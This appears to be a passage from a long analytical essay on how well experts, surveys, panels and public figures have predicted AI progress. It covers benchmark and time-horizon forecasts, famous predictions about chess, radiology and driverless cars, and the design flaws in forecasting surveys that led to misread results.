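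### Early signs for the 2026 survey

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, closing it on January 25, and cannot score it until the year ends. AI Futures Project reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than its staff had expected.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, used the time-horizon trend to make her own forecast in January 2026. The longest 50% horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she already thought her forecast was much too low. If the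 work week reported in November means about 40 hours, the result is close to the level she gave a 20% chance of exceeding.

The 2026 survey includes a direct question about the doubling time. In March, a Manifold prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gave about a 53% chance that the doubling time would be under four months. The reported 3.6 months would be close to the middle of that forecast. However, the survey specifies its own method of calculation, which will include METR's new tasks only if they are comparable in difficulty to the old ones.

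### What a trend adds

A trend helps with a one-year benchmark forecast because the forecaster knows the current best score, which can't fall, and roughly how fast it has been rising. Most milestones in the researcher surveys have no comparable record of scores. A robot either folds laundry as well as a shop employee or it doesn't, so respondents have to judge how hard the remaining problems are. The Cybench forecasts suggest that such judgments are less accurate than extrapolating a trend, even when scores exist, since many respondents reasoned from how difficult the tasks looked and underestimated the gain by almost half.

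This comparison is imperfect because the AI Digest respondents followed the field unusually closely and had to forecast only one year ahead. The Hypermind forecasters in 2021 also began with a one-year question and missed badly on MATH, but the benchmark was new and the best score was about 7%, so they had hardly any trend to extrapolate. FrontierMath was similarly new in 2024, and one announcement completely changed its apparent trend. Trends are most useful when a benchmark has several years of results and scores are still far from the maximum.

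Forecasts that extend past trends also fail when growth speeds up, as it did for company revenue. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the average METR found for 2019 to 2025. More recent models had been improving faster, and a doubling time of four months would have given about 6.4 hours. The panelists may not have done this calculation, but it shows that the choice of which years to extend made almost a twofold difference within eight months.

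The panel's longer-range forecast fell well below the trend. The median expert did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling would take about two and a half to three years. The experts' answers imply that progress would be at least four times slower after 2026. At the rate they expected for 2026, models would reach eight hours by about September 2027.

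## Predictions by named researchers and company leaders

Predictions made in talks and interviews usually lack the probabilities and clear definitions needed to score them, so they are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than answers to a survey or a panel. People also repeat the predictions that proved spectacularly right or wrong and forget the dull ones, so a list of famous predictions is a poor guide to how often such predictions succeed. Collecting predictions systematically reduces this selection bias but does not supply the missing probabilities and definitions.

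### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzes the best-known collection of AI predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute searched the literature and found 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year by which the predictor saw a 50% chance, if stated. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgment because they could mean a range or an end date, and the two readings give dates fifteen years apart.

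About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence that experts prefer that range. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory did poorly, since only 12 of the 55 predictions by people whose lifespan they could estimate fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

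Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That finding was a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered and both authors agreed. The spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had one for whether a prediction rested on "expert authority," which seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

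| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

In predictions made since 2000, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI in 2033 and the median other AI researcher in 2051. This gap doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, because people who think AGI is close have more reason to make a career of it. Armstrong also warns that the data are extremely sparse. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, without duplicates or survey results, that contains only 65 predictions.

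Like the survey forecasts, the cleaned data give some support to the idea that the predicted date recedes as time passes. Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar waiting times. However, most were made within twenty years of one another, and the six made before 1980 all had waiting times shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction that it would arrive by then had failed. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 such predictions and thought it worrying that their waiting times resembled those of the predictions still open. But the resemblance does not measure accuracy, because there were no successful predictions to compare the failed ones with, and a twenty-year forecast that failed when made in 1960 could still be right when made in 2010.

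The dataset is more useful for showing how public statements differ from private opinions. AI Impacts compared it with seven surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, although about half of them showed no clear difference. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two reasons to expect such a gap: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. People who rely only on prominent figures' public statements will therefore probably expect AI milestones too soon.

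### Chess champions and radiologists

In a banquet address in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion," unless the rules barred it from competing. He had written the address with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Both men were founders of AI research and had already built a program that proved theorems in logic. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the address.

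He made three other predictions for the same decade, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes in full. He predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements." The phrase "qualitative statements" makes the psychology prediction almost impossible to disprove, since a theory written in ordinary prose is arguably a qualitative statement. The chess prediction became famous partly because it was the only one of the four that was easy to check.

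Simon never gave up his 1957 prediction that a computer would become the best chess player. When a computer scientist asked him for the reference in 1998, he replied that he regarded his predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again. *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) records the exchange. He was right about the outcome, which many people in 1957 would have denied, but he was wrong about the date by thirty years, which matters a great deal to anyone planning around a forecast.

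Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar mistake at a conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, according to the transcription in *is the singularity near*. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

The ten years in Hinton's prediction have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since 2016. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hospitals can't find enough radiologists, and following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse.

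The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would take over the reading of scans, a subject within his expertise. His advice about training also depended on subjects he had no special knowledge of: what else radiologists do, who is liable for a missed tumor, and how regulators treat new software. Reading scans takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

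Hinton defended himself along the same lines in May 2025, saying that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. But the narrower prediction did badly too. Gans cites a review by Deena Mousa, which found that most radiology models looked for a single condition in one type of image. A radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. That description is from 2025 and may already be out of date, but it means the five-year version of the forecast was wrong about what the models could do as well as about employment.

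### Driverless cars, promised and delivered

Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted the arrival of driverless cars. In October 2015 he said that "Tesla will have a car that can do full autonomy in about three years." In April 2019 he said that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road." In each year from 2020 to 2023, he expected Tesla's cars to drive themselves by the end of that year.

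Tesla started a paid taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee supervising in each car. By November 2026 its cars were driving autonomously in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Even on a generous reading, the 2015 forecast was about seven years too early, and the million robotaxis have still not appeared.

On December 3, 2026, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless system would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Unusually for a public prediction, it included a probability. If the prediction fails, its squared error will be 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. It is unclear what would count as success, because a car might be able to drive itself in a country that doesn't allow it to. Nine EU countries have approved Tesla's software, but only with a driver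 supervising. Google's sister company Waymo already runs driverless taxis commercially in eight states.

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel to show how slow progress would be, and he has scored them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had thought them very pessimistic. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

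Much of Brooks's good record comes from the form of his predictions. In many, he says only that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they count as correct if it happens decades later or never. He also has to decide what counts as driverless. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pickup and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo seems to have done this years ago. Brooks treats the prediction as still open, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) he explains that remote staff step in when Waymo's cars get confused, so the cars do not really drive themselves. The distinction is real, but most passengers would say the prediction had failed.

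He was less strict about his prediction that such services would not reach 50 large cities before 2028. He agreed to count services like Waymo's, which made the prediction easier to refute, and he still expects to be right.

### Go, and what language models could not do

In a 2014 interview, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer might beat a top professional on equal terms in about ten years, though he said he did not like making predictions. His estimate fitted what specialists knew. That July, *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explained that the best programs still could not master Go because it allows so many possible moves.

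DeepMind announced its Go program in *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) in January 2016, and that March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Coulom had expected this to take ten years, but it took about two. His error was proportionally as large as that of Simon, who had expected chess to take ten years when it took forty. Coulom gets much less blame, perhaps because his prediction was tentative and the surprise was a pleasant one.

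Skeptics of language models have made the same kind of error more recently. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a podcast interview that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly. His prediction would be hard to test if, as he could argue, a correct answer is not the same as understanding.

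In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on his labor economics midterm and bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm in March 2023, about two months into the six-year bet, though one exam could not settle it.

In 2023 Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, predicted that models might solve a particular word puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at some similar task that people find easy. The puzzle asks for 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. A person can solve it by writing two pairs and two triples and filling the other ten places with different words. Taylor later marked her prediction false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from models trained to reason before answering.

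In 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI skeptic, predicted that by the end of that year no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks he had listed for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. One task was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Taylor ruled that Marcus was right. His prediction covered only months, so there was far less time for it to be proved wrong than LeCun's, which was in effect "never."

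### A scenario, and two sets of odds

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, posted *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI. It has a reputation for foresight because it described popular chatbots, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars and models that work through problems in many written steps. These developments were much less obvious before ChatGPT than they seem now.

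He got some details wrong, underestimating some developments and overestimating others. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories by 2026, which has not happened on anything like that scale.

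Judging Kokotajlo's scenario by whether all of it came true would be unfair, because a scenario with 20 independent details, each 80% likely, has only about a 1% chance of being entirely right. A fair judge would list the details in advance and score each one, but Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so admirers and critics can each choose the details they like. His scenario is good evidence that someone in 2021 could foresee the general course of language models, but weaker evidence of how accurate his next predictions will be.

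Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, had argued for years about whether progress would be gradual, as Christiano expected, or come in sudden jumps. To find a testable disagreement, they each estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold in July 2025.

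Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought an AI was unlikely to reach gold, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability. Now that one has, someone who had trusted the two men equally should favor Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had reached gold, they should have moved toward Christiano, but only to about 52%, because both men had expected that result. Neither forecast did well, with a Brier score (squared error) of 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano.

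Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. The winning models failed on the sixth problem in 2025, so he did better on that forecast. The exchange is only weak evidence about who forecasts better, and even weaker evidence about sudden jumps, since steady progress that was faster than Christiano expected could also produce an early gold medal.

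### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He did not say whose code he meant, and whether the prediction came true depends on that.

Taylor ruled the prediction "false in the relevant sense" in a review of AI predictions on the forum LessWrong, where she posts as jessicata. Readers argued with her in the comments, and between them they considered several possible meanings:

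| Whose code counts | Verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every line generated anywhere | Possibly true, but a simple script can generate endless lines |
| Code that large technology companies added to their products | Probably false, in Taylor's judgment |
| Code at Anthropic | False, according to an evaluation that one reader cited |
| Economically useful code everywhere | Probably false, though one reader thought the share could be high |

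One reader doubted that Anthropic is the most favorable place to test the prediction, even though its staff have every reason to use their own product. Programmers at ordinary companies write a lot of routine code that closely resembles what others have written, so AI might do a larger share of the work there than at a lab building something new.

How the code is counted matters as much as which company is measured. If an AI drafts 900 lines and a programmer writes 100, the AI has written 90% of the code. If the programmer then keeps all of her own lines but only a third of the AI's, the AI's share of the finished program is 75%. Neither figure measures how much of the work the AI did, because the programmer also decided what to build and found the mistakes.

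By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. Amodei's forecast now looks early rather than foolish, but on most reasonable readings it did not come true within the six months he gave.

### Eleven predictions about 2025

Taylor's yearly review gives a broader sample than the famous cases do. She collects predictions from posts, interviews and essays, and checks older ones whose dates have passed. She prefers specific claims about the near future because she can check them soonest. She calls the result a convenience sample, so it does not represent everyone who makes predictions about AI.

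The latest edition has verdicts on eleven predictions about 2025. Taylor judged Marcus's prediction correct, another partly correct, and the other nine false or probably false, though one of the nine had come close. Eight of the nine overestimated AI, and the exception involved her own word puzzle. The nine included Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, and a pseudonymous commentator's claim that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

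The review's poor result for the optimists overstates their error. Taylor points out that people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future than people who expect an uneventful year. Most of the predictions also came without a probability, so a guess counts as much as a firm belief in the review.

Marking a prediction true or false can hide how confident the forecaster was and how close the date was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked this false, but the squared error is only 0.36, and an OpenAI model solved one in September 2026. McLau was less than a year out on an event that the conference researchers had placed around 2050.

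The review also lists predictions about 2026, some of which can already be checked. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, so he was right if that rate is enough. David Patterson said there was "zero chance we won't reach AGI by the end of next year." By AGI he meant AI that could do every job, but AI cannot yet do an electrician's job, for example.

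### Capability and adoption

Public predictions about AI, including Hinton's and Amodei's, often mix forecasts of what a system can do (capability) with forecasts of how much people will use it (adoption). The errors look less random when the two are separated.

| Prediction | Kind | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | Capability | 10 years | 40 years |
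| Top professional at Go (Coulom, 2014) | Capability | About 10 years | About 2 years |
| Expert at Diplomacy (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Capability | About 4 years | About 1 year |
| No need to train radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | Adoption | 5 to 10 years | More than 10 years |
| A million robotaxis (Musk, 2019) | Adoption | About 1 year | More than 7 years |
| Half of white-collar jobs (commentator, 2025) | Adoption | 6 months | More than a year |

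In these cases, some capability forecasts were too early and others too late, while every adoption forecast was too early. Brooks offers a plausible explanation, arguing that research ideas, hype, large deployments and economic change each move at their own speed, and that many people go wrong by assuming the speeds are the same. A forecaster who treats the date when a machine can do a job as the date when it will be doing the job is more likely to be too early than too late.

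Six well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and some are hard to classify. The forecast that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 failed first on capability, not regulation, because the company's cars could not drive safely without a person watching. Hinton's five-year forecast also failed first on capability.

The AI Digest survey also contains a clear exception. Its median forecast for AI companies' revenue was about half the actual figure. Revenue measures adoption, which came faster than forecast. Anyone can subscribe to a chatbot in a few minutes, whereas a hospital or a city needs approvals, insurance and someone accountable for failures before adopting AI. Forecasts may therefore tend to be too early mainly for uses of AI that need permission from many people.

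The breadth of a prediction may also affect how it fares. Several skeptics were wrong because they named one task that a model would fail, and work by labs or ordinary progress soon enabled models to do it. The boldest optimists were wrong because they made claims about "any single human," "all jobs" or half of all office work, which fail if AI falls short in even a few important areas.

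## Why the errors arose and what better questions do

Forecasters have made several kinds of errors about AI, and one explanation is unlikely to cover them all. In 2022, researchers predicted that a poker win was five years away, when a program had already achieved it. The well-informed respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated company revenue by almost half. The table lists six proposed causes, the remedy each suggests, and where organizers have tried it.

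| Proposed cause | Remedy | Where organizers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Little prior thought | Repeat questions to the same people | The standing expert panel |
| Poor knowledge of current systems | Include tasks AI has already done | AI Impacts surveys, unintentionally |
| Intuition instead of trend data | Show current scores and ask about the next one to three years | AI Digest, the expert panel |
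| Ambiguous thresholds | Fix the resolution criteria in advance | Tournaments, AI Digest, the expert panel |
| No reward for accuracy | Pay for accuracy | Hypermind, the 2022 tournament, the expert panel |
| Little skill in forecasting | Give more weight to people with good records | Metaculus |

### Little prior thought

Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 conference survey had thought a great deal about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. Grace and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that people with an ideological interest in AI's future did not dominate the sample, although it might seem to explain poor forecasts.

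The 7.6% figure may also understate how much respondents had thought about the subject. For a parallel question about social impacts, AI Impacts explained "a great deal" as "This has been a particular interest of mine." The next option down, "a lot," was for people who had thought enough to have their own views. If the timing question used the same scale, the 7.6% excludes everyone who had formed a view without taking a special interest. A researcher who had never thought about smarter-than-human machines could still have known exactly how well models wrote Python.

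The survey's large framing effects suggest that many people made up their forecasts on the spot. But participants in the 2022 tournament had four months to think and still badly underestimated benchmark scores, so lack of thought can't be the whole cause. A direct test would compare the milestone dates predicted by respondents who had thought a great deal about AI timing with those predicted by everyone else.

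Asking the same people again gives them a reason to keep thinking, and it separates real changes of mind from changes in who replied. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, the experts' average rating rose by 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Among all the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their rating and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Two separate samples would have shown the small average rise but not most of these individual changes. It is still unknown whether asking people again also makes them more accurate.

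### Not knowing what systems can already do

The poker answer is the best evidence for this cause, although some respondents may have thought the question was about a harder task. AI Impacts included the question only because it had been in the 2016 survey, not to check respondents' knowledge.

A deliberate control item would remove the doubt. The organizers would warn respondents that AI may already have done some of the tasks, and offer "already feasible" as an answer. Poker would make a good control because few people dispute the result. Graders can disagree about what the Python task requires, so it would make a poor one. The list would also need a task that AI clearly can't do yet, to catch people who tick "already feasible" for everything.

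The organizers could then compare the forecasts of people who passed these checks with those of people who failed. If the informed group gave much earlier dates for the remaining tasks, ignorance of current systems would explain much of the error. If the dates were about the same, the cause would have to be something else. The checks would take each respondent perhaps a minute, which seems worthwhile to settle a question that has made the 2022 and 2023 results so hard to interpret.

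### Guessing instead of extending a trend

In the AI Digest survey, people who used past rates of improvement seem to have done better than people who guessed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* groups the written reasons for the RE-Bench forecasts by the score predicted. People who predicted scores below 0.9 gave little reasoning, such as "this was a naive guess." People who predicted between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on earlier gains, and the result, 1.13, fell in their range. However, few respondents explained their forecasts, and those who extrapolated often got different answers.

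Showing respondents the current score makes extrapolation easier, but an outdated figure can mislead them, as AI Digest's revenue baseline did. Dating each figure would help, and so would including several past scores, since one score can't show a rate of change. Good data series often don't exist for AI's effects outside the laboratory. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why respondents did worse on questions about those effects, and recommends collecting more data on them.

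Trends are most useful over short periods, and a forecast for next year can be scored while people still remember why they made it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, lists support for tournaments on intermediate milestones among the investments that could build on existing forecasting platforms. A short forecast period doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the Hypermind forecasters found with MATH. It can also be too long for a measure that changes quickly, as the panel's forecast of METR's time horizon showed.

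AI Impacts could add shorter horizons to its survey and still compare the results with earlier rounds. It could ask a random subset of respondents for probabilities one, two and three years ahead, and ask everyone else about the old horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years.

### Thresholds that people read differently

Even a careful definition can be misunderstood. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. They measured progress by "effective compute," which combines larger computers with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029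 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

Despite this precision, METR saw signs in participants' written reasons that some had understood the concepts differently. Experts generally thought a tripling implied artificial general intelligence (AGI), while superforecasters were split. Two people could give different probabilities for the societal effects of a tripling because they were picturing different events.

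Clearer thresholds would not remove all disagreement. The RAND report finds that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Fixed criteria do reliably let a judge score the answers later. But the questions that are easiest to score, such as next year's result on a benchmark, are often not the ones people most want answered.

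### What the panel's 23% measured

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tried to make a very broad question scoreable, but the answers were easy to misread. The organizers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The report by Murphy and colleagues at first wrongly presented this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

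The blogger titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* separates three questions that the report had confused. Someone might think rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she expects a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, with about 86% of panelists choosing it. If it doesn't, she still expects a 20% chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice, with 20% of panelists choosing it.

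| Question | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Her own belief | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 | 36% |
| What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? | 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% | 35% |

The organizers asked the third question, described the second in a footnote and reported the first. The answers to these questions can differ widely. On the same assumptions, someone who literally meant that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would put the chance of rapid progress at only about 5%.

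The best answer to the third question depends on the scoring rule. The organizers score it by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible results, 35%. If they used absolute error, it would be the median, which is 20% because she thinks rapid progress is unlikely. Hardly anyone would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

Elections offer a more familiar version of the mistake. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) gives the example of a candidate forecast to win 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points. She loses only if the forecast is too high by more than one standard error, so her chance of winning the popular vote is about 84%, and reporting it as 52% would be badly wrong.

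The organizers corrected the report after two readers, titotal and Yarrow Bouchard, objected. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The original version had already spread, and in December 2025 Wladawsky-Berger (2025) told his blog's readers that experts saw "only a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

The correction fixes the description but can't show which question people thought they were answering. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, has said he misread it. The 23% may therefore mix probabilities with predicted shares, so it is safest not to treat it as either.

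The scenarios also had no option for people who expected less progress than the slow one described. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. A commenter on titotal's post points out that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. For people who expected less, "slow" was the nearest option, and its description may have made rapid progress seem more normal.

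The institute had sensible reasons for asking experts to predict other panelists' votes. Votes can be counted in 2030, even if nobody can objectively settle whether progress was "rapid." Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, also argues that a stubborn expert who will call any outcome rapid can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say. But titotal replies that an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panelists will answer at random.

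People are also not especially good at predicting their peers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey in which experts in AI research and policy predicted, on average, that their group's median answer to a question about timing would be 32%, when it was actually 50%. The organizers based part of participants' pay on such predictions, a method that rewards knowledge of other people's opinions.

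A better design, which titotal proposes, would ask separately for the probability of each scenario, the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who would recognize rapid progress if it happened. The organizers could score the last two and treat the first as a statement of belief. Karger says the error has no large effect on the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, since the question was one of 18, but it was also one of the few that asked about AI progress as a whole.

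### Rewards and forecasting skill

AI Impacts paid its respondents for taking part, whatever they predicted. People might forecast more carefully if their pay depended on accuracy, but there is little evidence that this was the main cause of the errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI in a contest that rewarded accuracy. Hypermind offered cash prizes and still failed on MATH, while AI Digest's respondents, who competed mostly for reputation, forecast several benchmarks well. These groups differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of money. To measure it, an organizer would have to pay a random half of the same sample for accuracy.

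Lack of forecasting skill is a more plausible cause. *Long range subjective probability* describes an earlier project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts struggled to outperform specialists from other fields. When predicting changes of political leader, they also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies. The paper adds that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

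General forecasting skill, though, was not enough to predict AI progress accurately. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had proven records on other subjects but did worse than the experts on all four AI results. Forecasting AI well probably requires both careful estimation and close knowledge of current work in the field.

Weighting people by past accuracy is a way to find those who have both. Forecasting skill persists, at least in geopolitics. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, but warns that other kinds of question might give a different result. On AI questions, Metaculus's weighted forecast had a better Brier score than the plain median. The superforecasters' failure suggests that the weights should come from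 earlier AI questions where possible.

### A good record and distant questions

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the participants with the best short-range records in the 2022 tournament agreed about the distant future, since everyone else could then adopt their view. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

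Accurate forecasters held no distinctive position on long-run risk, so giving them more weight would hardly change the group's answer. They might still be better at judging that risk, but nobody can check until much later. The accuracy measure also covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so a person who understood AI very well could have had a mediocre overall score.

The experts did better on the AI questions, which is a reason to listen to their views on near-term AI progress but much weaker evidence about the end of the century. It doesn't show that the tournament's AI experts were right to give AI a median 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%. The four AI results all depended on progress in language models, and a person can foresee high test scores without knowing whether capable systems will be dangerous or how well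 people will control them.

Questions that resolve in the medium term may help. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute plans to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-run risks.

### Whether to shorten every forecast

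Many readers think experts' current dates should be moved earlier because their past dates were too late. This is sound if the forecasters have a lasting bias and haven't already corrected for it. A builder whose projects always take twice as long as he says will probably be late again, so his client should double the estimate. But if the builder has already doubled it himself, doubling it again will make it twice as long as it should be.

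AI researchers have already made at least part of the correction. In 2022, their pooled forecast put machines that could outperform people at every task 37 years away. In 2023, after ChatGPT, the forecast was 24 years, about 35% shorter. A reader who shortens the 2023 forecast by another 35% because ChatGPT surprised everyone gets about 2039 instead of 2047. The earlier date may turn out to be more accurate, but ChatGPT is no longer a good reason to choose it, because the respondents had already taken ChatGPT into account.

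They may not have taken enough account of it. The average date for individual tasks moved only one year earlier, so those forecasts have more room for further correction. Showing this would take evidence that forecasts made after the update are also too slow. By the end of 2026, AI had clearly met about as many of the eighteen recent or disputed tasks as the 2023 survey implied, and about twice as many if the probable cases count. This supports shortening the forecasts for mathematics and software, which account for most of the tasks met early, but not the forecast for folding laundry.

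A correction learned from one survey can also fail on the next. Levermore tried rescaling the 2016 forecasts and found that they scored best unchanged. Anyone who applied that lesson to the 2022 forecasts would have left them unchanged too, although they were far too late for nine milestones. In some fields, forecasters made the opposite error. They expected too much from carbon capture and from language models as laboratory assistants, and most of the well-known predictions about driverless cars and job losses gave dates that were far too early.

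Adjusting a forecast for news the forecasters didn't have is much easier to justify than adjusting it for their bias. People who answered in October 2023 knew nothing about the next three years of progress, so a reader in December 2026 should take that progress into account. The same reasoning applies to panelists who predicted time horizons before METR published its figure for Mythos, but not to a forecast that well-informed people made last week.

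When several forecasts move together, readers can count the same news more than once. The RAND report notes that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted toward earlier dates for AGI, and it treats their agreement as strengthening the signal because the methods are independent. The methods do produce their dates independently, but the people behind all three saw the same advances in language models, so the shifts are not three separate reasons to expect AGI sooner.

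When past errors went in both directions, it is better to widen the forecast than to shift its middle. AI Digest's respondents were overconfident about company revenue as well as too low, because their ranges missed the result too often. A wider forecast gives more probability to an early arrival without assuming that every milestone will come early. This is more useful to a planner who needs to be ready for the early case, and someone waiting for a laundry robot is less likely to expect it too soon.
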